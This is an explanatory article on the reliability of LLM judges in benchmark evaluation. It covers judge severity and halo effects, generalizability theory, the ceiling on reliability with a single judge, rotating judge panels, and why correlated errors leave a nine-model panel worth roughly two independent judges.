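A judge is biased under any sensible standard if it changes its verdict when only the order of the responses or the identity of the author changes, because neither is evidence of quality. Whether a preference for length or formatting is a bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, so a judge assessing ease of use should reward it, but the same preference is a bias if the judge is assessing whether the recipe is correct.

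A judge's standards can be stable enough to identify it. Nasser (2026), in *Evaluative Fingerprints*, had nine judges evaluate 120 items three times each. Each judge was consistent with itself, but the judges barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042). A classifier could tell which judge had produced an evaluation 77.1% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

The nine judges could still rank systems in similar ways. Krippendorff's alpha, when it compares numerical scores, also falls when judges differ in severity. If one judge's scores ranged from 5.0 to 5.4 and another's were always exactly two points higher, alpha would be close to −1, although both judges put every response in the same order. Alpha was below zero on two of the qualities Nasser measured, and differences in severity are one possible reason. These differences would also help a classifier identify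 the judges.

### Do judges follow their stated criteria?

The invented example with X and Y assumes that a judge's scores for accuracy and clarity, and the weight it gives each, completely determine its overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) tests that assumption on Arena-Hard Auto, the automatically judged benchmark that Yorke also used. It measures how well judges' overall verdicts follow from their own scores on the separate criteria. When DeepSeek-R1-32B was the judge, those scores left more than 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

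Some of that variation may be noise, since no set of criteria can predict a verdict that changes at random. The rest may come from preferences outside the criteria, or from rules that a simple weighting can't represent, such as rejecting any answer with a serious error. Repeating the verdicts would help separate noise from these other causes. If the judge gives the same overall verdict each time and the criteria still fail to predict it, the judge is applying some other standard.

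Scores on different criteria were also highly correlated, with correlations above 0.93. Good responses may be good in every respect, or the judge may have based every score on one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. In either case, changing the weights would hardly change the ranking. If X scores 8 for both accuracy and clarity and Y scores 7 for both, X wins under any weighting. Different weights can therefore explain a disagreement only between judges that distinguish the criteria.

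More explicit instructions may have little effect. Yorke's accuracy-first criteria, for example, barely changed the benchmark score. Yang, Hu and colleagues had more success changing the procedure. Asking judges to compare responses on one quality at a time, instead of giving a single overall verdict, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

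## Measuring each source of disagreement separately

If several judges score the same responses more than once, an evaluator can estimate how much of their disagreement comes from severity, from preferences for particular systems and from noise. The standard method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. It splits the variance of a set of scores into parts with different causes, then predicts how much error would remain with more judges, items or repeats. Education researchers have long used it to study human examiners. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used it to compare two human and seven AI raters of 120 Chinese-language essays.

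### Splitting the variance

Anand applies the theory to benchmarks. The table lists the components of the variance. The last column assumes that every judge scores every system on every item.

| Part | What varies | Can it distort the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Systems' average scores across judges and items | No, this is what the ranking should reflect |
| Item | Some prompts bring every system lower scores | No |
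| Judge | Severity | No |
| Item × judge | A judge is harsher on some prompts, whichever system answers | No |
| System × item | A system does better on some prompts than on others | Yes |
| System × judge | Judge idiosyncrasy | Yes |
| System × item × judge | A judge reacts unusually to one system's response to one prompt | Yes |
| Noise | The same judge scores the same response differently on a repeat | Yes |

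The multiplication sign marks an interaction, which is the part of a score that the separate effects don't account for. Suppose Judge 1 gives system A a 7 and system B a 5, while Judge 2 gives both a 5. The overall average is 5.5. A's average is half a point above that, and so is Judge 1's. With only those two effects, Judge 1 would have given A a 6.5. The remaining half point is the interaction. We can't tell from these scores whether Judge 1 overrates A or Judge 2 underrates it.

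Estimating each source of disagreement separately requires every judge to score every response more than once. If Judge 1 scores only A and Judge 2 scores only B, a difference between the scores could come from quality, severity or idiosyncrasy. If each judge scores each response only once, an unusual reaction to one response looks the same as noise. Repeated scores can separate the two because only the reaction will recur.

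Repeated scores are useful only if the judge evaluates the response again each time. Anand asked for three scores per response, but the service that relayed the requests initially answered 99.8% of the repeats from its cache. Every judge would have appeared perfectly consistent if Anand had not noticed the recurring response identifiers.

The estimates also depend on how many judges take part. In an example with simulated scores from three judge models, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimates the variance in severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three judges are too few to show how much judges in general differ.

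### When judges score different systems

Severity cancels out of a ranking only when the same judges score all the systems. Leaderboards often break this condition, for example when a new judge model replaces the old one and scores only the systems added since then.

An evaluator can correct for differences in severity between judges if they scored some of the same systems. Suppose Judge 1 gives A a 5 and C a 3, and Judge 2 gives B a 7 and C a 6. B's raw score is two points higher than A's. But Judge 2 scored C three points higher than Judge 1 did, so Judge 1 would probably give B about a 4, one point below A. This correction assumes that Judge 2 is equally lenient towards every system. If Judge 2 is lenient only towards C, the correction is wrong. To check, the evaluator needs both judges to score more of the same systems.

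The many-facet Rasch model makes this kind of adjustment for a whole data set. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for LLMs that rate social media comments. For a benchmark, it takes the form

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = system's ability − item's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for k

The threshold describes how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. Each step has its own threshold, so moving from 1 to 2 need not mean as much as moving from 4 to 5.

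The thresholds can also show that a scale is not working as intended, even when judges agree on their answers. Nine LLMs answered ten questions about each comment, including one about violence. They agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but its thresholds were out of order, so some higher answers required a less hateful comment than the answers below them.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines the Rasch model with a Bradley–Terry model that includes terms for position, length and favoritism. On MT-Bench data, the corrected ranking and an uncorrected Bradley–Terry ranking had a tau of 0.80. They differed partly because the design was uneven, since Claude v1's responses appeared second far more often than first and Llama 13B's mostly appeared first. The corrections therefore affect the ranking,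 but without a known true ranking, this comparison can't establish whether they make it more accurate. In simulations with a known ranking, the corrected model usually did better than simple averages, especially when the design was uneven.

### Why one judge has a ceiling

Suppose J judges each score all systems on I items, R times per response. Writing σ² for the variance of each part, Anand's formula for the error in a system's average score is

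error variance = σ²(system × item) / I + σ²(system × judge) / J + σ²(system × item × judge) / (I × J) + σ²(noise) / (I × J × R)

Adding items reduces the system × item term because a system's strengths on particular prompts average out. Only adding judges reduces the system × judge term, because a judge that favors a system does so across prompts. Adding either reduces the three-way term, while repeating judgments reduces only the noise. Judge severity and item difficulty are absent because they affect all systems equally.

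Reliability compares this error with the real spread between systems:

reliability = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + error variance)

It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often require at least 0.8. With one judge and ever more items, every term that contains I shrinks towards zero. Only the system × judge term remains, so reliability approaches

ceiling = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

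In this example, the variances are 0.06 for systems, 0.04 for system × judge, 0.30 for system × item, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 0.10 for noise. The ceiling is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60. The table shows the effect of adding items and judges when each judge scores each response once.

| Judges | Items | Scores per system | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
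| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.035 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.012 | 0.84 |

Sixty scores from two judges give a more reliable result than any number of scores from one judge. A ceiling of 0.60 also means that two judges' average scores for the systems would correlate at about 0.60 if each judge scored an unlimited number of items.

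The ceiling applies when the evaluator wants a result that other judges would reproduce. An evaluator who only wants to know what one judge prefers can treat that judge's preferences as part of the answer. In Kishore's example, reliability rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the claim covers only the three models used, rather than comparable models in general.

### How high the ceiling is

Anand measured these variances with 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on items from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and on a fourth set of items that Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. The judges used the same instructions and 0-to-5 scale on all four sets.

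Three of the nine judges were included to test how much the choice of judges matters: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel. The table shows the ceiling for one judge and how many judges are needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three scores per response.

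| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With the six current judges, only MT-Bench stays below 0.8. Its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so a single current judge may still reach 0.8 there. The data also show that the choice of judges can matter more than the number of items.

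The scoring instructions also matter. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. All three changes were made together, so the test can't show which of them helped.

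The number of items needed to reach a target reliability becomes unstable when the target is close to the ceiling. Before Anand matched the two data sets, the ceiling with MT-Bench's own procedure was 0.804, and one judge would have needed 860 items to reach 0.8. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so one judge could not have reached 0.8 with any number of items. For a reliability of 0.75, one judge needs 77 items and two judges need 30.

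Pairwise comparison almost removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 items, twice in each order. Part of the improvement may come from the fact that pairwise verdicts, unlike numerical scores, have no spacing for judges to disagree on. If one judge gives three systems 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, their rankings are identical, but the calculation counts the difference in spacing as a system × judge interaction.

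Position bias offset some of this advantage. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and the effect reached 25 points for one system. Across 53 published comparisons that Anand collected, the median claimed improvement in win rate was only 7.0 points. Even if one judge compared two systems on 500 items in both orders, their win rates would have to differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable. A high ceiling means that judges agree about large differences, but a benchmark may still be unable to detect small ones.

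The pairwise test covered only 11 systems after Anand removed incomplete data. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and such a wide range makes agreement easier, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the 2023 models. Anand did not use the benchmarks' own pairwise instructions, so the result may not hold exactly under those instructions.

The pointwise results have limits too. The main panel came from only two model families, and in a test with five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between families as within them. A ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. When Anand counted each of the 14 models as one system, rather than counting each prompt configuration separately, the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

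### Rotating the judges

Measuring the variances requires many repeated scores, but an evaluator doesn't need to collect them for every later leaderboard. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating a panel of judges over the items. With five judges and MT-Bench's 80 questions, each judge scores every system's answers to 16 questions. Each answer gets one score, so the evaluation needs no more judge calls than it would with a single judge. The evaluator should shuffle the questions first, or one judge might get most of the mathematics and another most of the writing.

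Each judge scores an equal share of every system's answers, so every system's average includes the same mix of lenient and harsh judges. Rotating the judges also reduces the effect of one judge's bias for or against a particular system. If one of five judges gives system C an extra 1.5 points, C's average rises by only 0.3 points, the same as if all five judges had scored every answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with five models that served as systems and judges. The reference ranking came from the average scores of all five judges on ten answers per question. The table compares four ways of allocating five judge calls per question for each system. The last column shows how often the top-ranked system differed from the one in the reference ranking.

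| Method | Tau with the reference ranking | Different system in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.661 | 51.3% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.916 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.938 | 27.2% |
| Judges rotate over five answers | 0.960 | 20.0% |

Random assignment can give a system more than its share of lenient judges. On MT-Bench, rotation reduced the variance of the systems' average scores by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. Having all five judges score one answer balances severity, but leaves more noise from variation in the system's answers. It also requires only one answer per question, while rotation requires five, but the comparison doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only judge calls.

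Increasing the number of judge calls per question from 5 to 50 did not improve the results from a single judge, which still chose a different winner from the reference 49% to 51% of the time. With rotation, this rate fell to 0.2%. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the rate for a single judge stayed near 20% because one of the five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked a different system first. The other three methods always chose the same winner as the reference.

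These figures measure agreement with the five-judge average, so an error all five share would remain in both the reference and the rotated scores. Rotation also doesn't completely cancel a judge's unusual reactions to particular questions, although those average out as the number of questions grows.

### Severity, halo and version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli used the same approach, with essays in place of systems, in an August 2026 audit of LLMs that grade essays. The 12 judges scored each of the 977 Portuguese essays three times, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance, differences in judges' severity for 16.7%, and judges' differing views of particular essays for 14.3%. Noise, the only part that repeated scoring could remove, accounted for 7.8%.

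On each set of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15% to 33%. The gap between extremes grows with the number of raters, but the standard deviation of severity doesn't, and it was 8 to 15 times as large for the LLMs as for the humans.

Severity changed when a newer model replaced an older one as judge. A positive number in the table means the newer judge gave higher scores on the 0 to 1,000 scale.

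| Judge replaced | New judge | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good classes would see a drop of 133 points. Agreement changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so hosting changes may have contributed to the shifts.

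A school or benchmark operator can detect such a shift without human labels by having both versions score the same essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100.

The audit also looked for a halo effect in the scores on separate criteria. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved how LLMs compare with trained humans on this effect. The preregistered comparison suggested that the LLMs showed at least as much halo, but it used Portuguese essays for the LLMs and English ones for the humans. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no LLM showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Requesting each criterion's score separately roughly halved the halo among the six cheapest judges.

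A judge's severity on one task may not carry over to another. Some of Sunkavalli's judges became harsher and others more lenient when asked for one overall score instead of five criterion scores. In the CyclicJudge experiments, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. An evaluator therefore can't measure severity once and apply the same correction everywhere.

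### What one judge's scores cannot reveal

Some reliability statistics need only one set of scores from one judge, so they appeal to evaluators who don't have a panel. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them. They come from classical test theory, which treats each score as a true score plus a single error, and from its later extensions.

One of the three is KR-20, a statistic from 1937 for tests whose items are either right or wrong. A judge might check whether each answer contains ten required facts and mark every fact as present or absent. With K facts, and p the share of answers in which the judge marks a given fact as present,

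KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over all facts / variance of the total scores)

KR-20 is high when answers that contain one fact tend to contain the others too. If every answer has an independent 50% chance of containing each of ten facts, the sum of the variances for each fact and the variance of the total scores are both 2.5 on average, so KR-20 is about zero even for a flawless judge.

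Zhu built answers to science questions and knew which facts each one contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly marked 4.72% of the facts in the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A reader who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge almost the same. The match was this close partly by luck, because the judge's errors tended to occur in the same answers, which raised the statistic. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.47.

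In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on one set of answers, while a judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a more varied set. A flawless judge also scored far below the maximum on Zhu's other two statistics, which concern pass or fail decisions.

The statistics fail because the same judge, with the same instructions, gives every verdict, so its errors can't be separated from real differences between responses and items. A lenient judge raises all the scores, and a judge that prefers one system makes that system look better. An evaluator can reveal some of these errors by adding other judges or rewording the instructions, or can compare the verdicts with known answers. Zhu used known answers to find that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing facts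 and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

The same problem affects Katoch and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favored systems from its own provider on MT-Bench. If GPT-4 is the only judge, its verdicts alone can't show whether it was biased toward those systems or whether they were actually better.

Repeating a request to one judge doesn't remove the disagreement that comes from the choice of model and wording. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated scores from the same model with the same instructions had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while a total of four scores, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

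### Separating the judges does not show which one is right

Even a complete design with many judges can't identify the most accurate one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges decide whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences in severity accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safety rate, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Severity matters when estimating a rate because a harsh judge lowers it. But the judge that reports the most violations may be too strict, or may be the only one that detects them. As Messing points out, finding the most accurate judge requires correct labels.

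Anand compared a panel's reliability, meaning how well it reproduces its own ranking, with its accuracy on SummEval, a collection of summaries that human experts had rated. Moving from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving before the panel reached full size.

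The experts agreed less with one another than the LLMs did. The variances Anand reports imply a ceiling for a single judge of about 0.75 for experts, 0.60 for crowd workers and 0.88 to 0.93 for LLMs. LLMs may agree more because they apply the criteria more consistently or because they make the same mistakes, and these variances can't distinguish the two explanations.

Kishore shows how a mistake shared by all the models can be mistaken for quality. Kishore simulated models that all gave longer responses higher scores than the simulated humans did. With four wordings and three models, reliability was 0.93, and the average model score had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score. The analysis counted the extra credit for length as a real difference between responses. Kishore found the bias only by comparing the gap between the model and human scores with the length of each response.

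## Why combining judges removes only part of the disagreement

The mathematical case for using several judges dates from 1785, when Condorcet published his jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

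Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. Five judges reach 84%, nine reach 90% and 25 reach 98%, because the share of correct votes settles near 70% as the number of judges grows, and a majority needs only more than half. If each judge is usually wrong, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

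### Judges who fall into the same trap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating votes as independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Anything that affects several voters at once, such as misleading evidence, makes their mistakes coincide. The models in a panel usually don't see one another's verdicts, but they all read the same responses and may have learned from much of the same text.

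Suppose each of nine judges has an 85% chance of being right on 80 of 100 items, but only a 10% chance on the other 20, which all contain a trap. Each judge is still right 70% of the time on average. If each had a 70% chance on every item, the majority would be right on about 90 items. Here it is right on only about 80, and adding more such judges would not raise it past 80.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings, but it can't correct misleading evidence. Likewise, nine judges given the same few passages couldn't have checked the solar cell medians any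 better than one.

### What an average removes

For numerical scores, the limit follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

variance = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

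If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of k judges has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the variance is 1 for one judge, 0.60 for three, 0.47 for nine and 0.41 for a hundred.

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting this equal to the panel's variance gives the effective number of judges:

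effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 2.1 independent judges, and even an unlimited panel would provide only as much as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighborhood often give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

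This variance covers errors that differ from response to response. A judge's constant bias for or against a system is a separate matter, and the panel's bias is simply the average of its members' biases:

panel bias = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ) / k

If one judge gives system C an extra 1.5 points and another takes 1.5 points away, the two biases cancel when their scores are averaged. In the first invented example, only Judge 3 favored C by 1.5 points, which put C above B in that judge's ranking. Averaging over all three judges reduces the bias to 0.5 points, and B leads again by 5.67 to 5.17. If all three judges had favored C by 1.5 points, C would lead by half a point, and adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't change that.

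| Source of error | Effect of adding judges | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Shrinks towards zero | Judges differ, and repeated verdicts change |
| Individual preferences in opposite directions | Cancel, completely if they balance | Judges differ in the same way on every repeat |
| Shared preference | Stays at full size | Judges agree |
| Shared ignorance | Leaves a tie if the judges guess, or a wrong order if they share a false belief | Judges disagree at random, or agree on the wrong order |

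### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The study also used SNLI, which has the same task with different texts; AlphaNLI, where judges choose which of two explanations fits a story better; and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses, as in an ordinary chatbot evaluation.

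| Dataset (1,000 items each) | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges provided 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same average correlation would provide 2.56.

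The last column comes from a simulation in which judges made mistakes independently of one another. Kohli gave each simulated judge a real judge's rates of mistaking one label for another, measured separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right 94.0% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

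The panel performed about as well as its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on the other three datasets. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it, though most of these gains were under a point.

Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't make the judges more independent. The effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting with all but one method. That method was unstable, doing better on RewardBench but worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

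### What an effective number of two means

A panel with an effective number of two can be more accurate than two judges. In the example with the trap, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.43, so nine judges have an effective number of 2.0, but a majority vote still raises accuracy from 70% to about 80%. Kohli's nine-judge panel also did better than its average member, with 72.0% accuracy on the MNLI items compared with 67.5%.

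Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how accurate their majority vote will be. The table shows two invented panels of three judges on four items.

| Item | Judges who are wrong in panel X | Judges who are wrong in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Items the majority gets right | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on two items, and any two judges are both wrong on one item. Independent errors would produce the same counts on average, so every correlation is zero and the effective number of judges is three in both panels. But the majority is right three times as often in panel X as in the other panel.

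*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the share of items on which every model is wrong limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, because no vote can be right on those items. Pairwise correlations don't determine this share. When 67 language models answered mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and the models were solving problems rather than judging solutions.

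### How much the human labels matter

Kohli's reference labels are majority opinions, and the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree. For example, 49 people might choose "neutral", 49 "contradiction" and two "follows". A judge that chooses "neutral" is then counted as wrong if the tie is broken in favor of "contradiction". Of the 51 MNLI items on which all nine judges were wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average across those 51 items, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer.

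Noise in the reference labels can look like an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for numerical scores. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with variance 1, and the reference scores contain errors of their own with variance 0.5. Subtracting the reference from each judge's score adds the same reference error to all nine results. Each result then has variance 1.5 and each pair has covariance 0.5, so the apparent correlation is 0.33. From this correlation, an evaluator would calculate an effective number of about 2.5 judges, even though all nine are independent.

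Several of Kohli's checks suggest that ambiguous labels aren't the main explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. RewardBench has a fixed correct choice for each pair rather than a majority opinion, and it had the lowest effective number of the four datasets.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred human labels for each item. These simulated people vote independently on every item, so only differences between items can correlate their errors. Their effective number on MNLI was 5.8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the models. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain part of the shortfall, but far from all of it. Real people might be more alike than this simulation assumes, because random draws ignore any lasting habits individual annotators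 have.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three language datasets and kept the full spread of human opinion in the reference. Against the most common human label, the panel's effective number was again about two (1.97 to 2.23). When they compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did, the 32 models matched human opinion about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, of how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5.

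The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is meant to reproduce, but all these values are far below 32. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise the second measure only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

Kohli acknowledges a different weakness in the comparison with the best judge, which is that finding that judge requires the correct labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so an evaluator couldn't have relied on one dataset's winner to be the best on the other. On MNLI, a judge picked at random from the nine would have had an expected accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel would have been the better choice for an evaluator without labels.

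Even with labels, the most accurate judges don't necessarily form the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and scored 25% to 56% higher on the variety measure. The models they removed ranked among the top six individually, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

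### Why a diverse panel did well in 2024

The original evidence for diverse panels of LLM judges looks more favorable. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models from different companies and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three sets of questions, the judges decided whether answers matched a reference answer. They also compared chatbot responses to produce a ranking, which the researchers checked against Chatbot Arena's. The first three columns show kappa with human verdicts.

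| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Tau with Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

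In the table, the 2024 panel beat its best member on two of the three question sets and on the Arena ranking, although Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that it beat the average judge, not the best one. Its leads on those two question sets were only 0.014 and 0.004, and it trailed by 0.006 on the third, HotpotQA. Kohli's panel was just as close to its best member on MNLI, but the gap was larger on SNLI, where one judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

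A majority vote works best when its members are about equally good. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, their majority is right only 87% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. The members of the 2024 panel had similar kappas, which reduced this problem.

The studies also measured different things. Kohli counted wrong verdicts on single items, while Verga and colleagues also measured how fairly judges treated each system, by comparing the system's accuracy under the judge's verdicts with its accuracy under human verdicts. On multi-step HotpotQA questions, the standard deviation of these differences across systems was 6.1 percentage points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2.2 with the panel. A smaller spread distorts the ranking less.

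The panel probably reduced the spread because its members had different favorites. On another question set, each model that served as a judge scored itself higher than the other judges did. When three judges vote, this favoritism changes a verdict only if a second judge also accepts the answer. A panel can therefore treat systems more fairly even if its members share many mistakes, as long as those mistakes affect all systems about equally. But a panel doesn't always rank systems better than its best members do, as the majority vote in Han and Kim's study showed.

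### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

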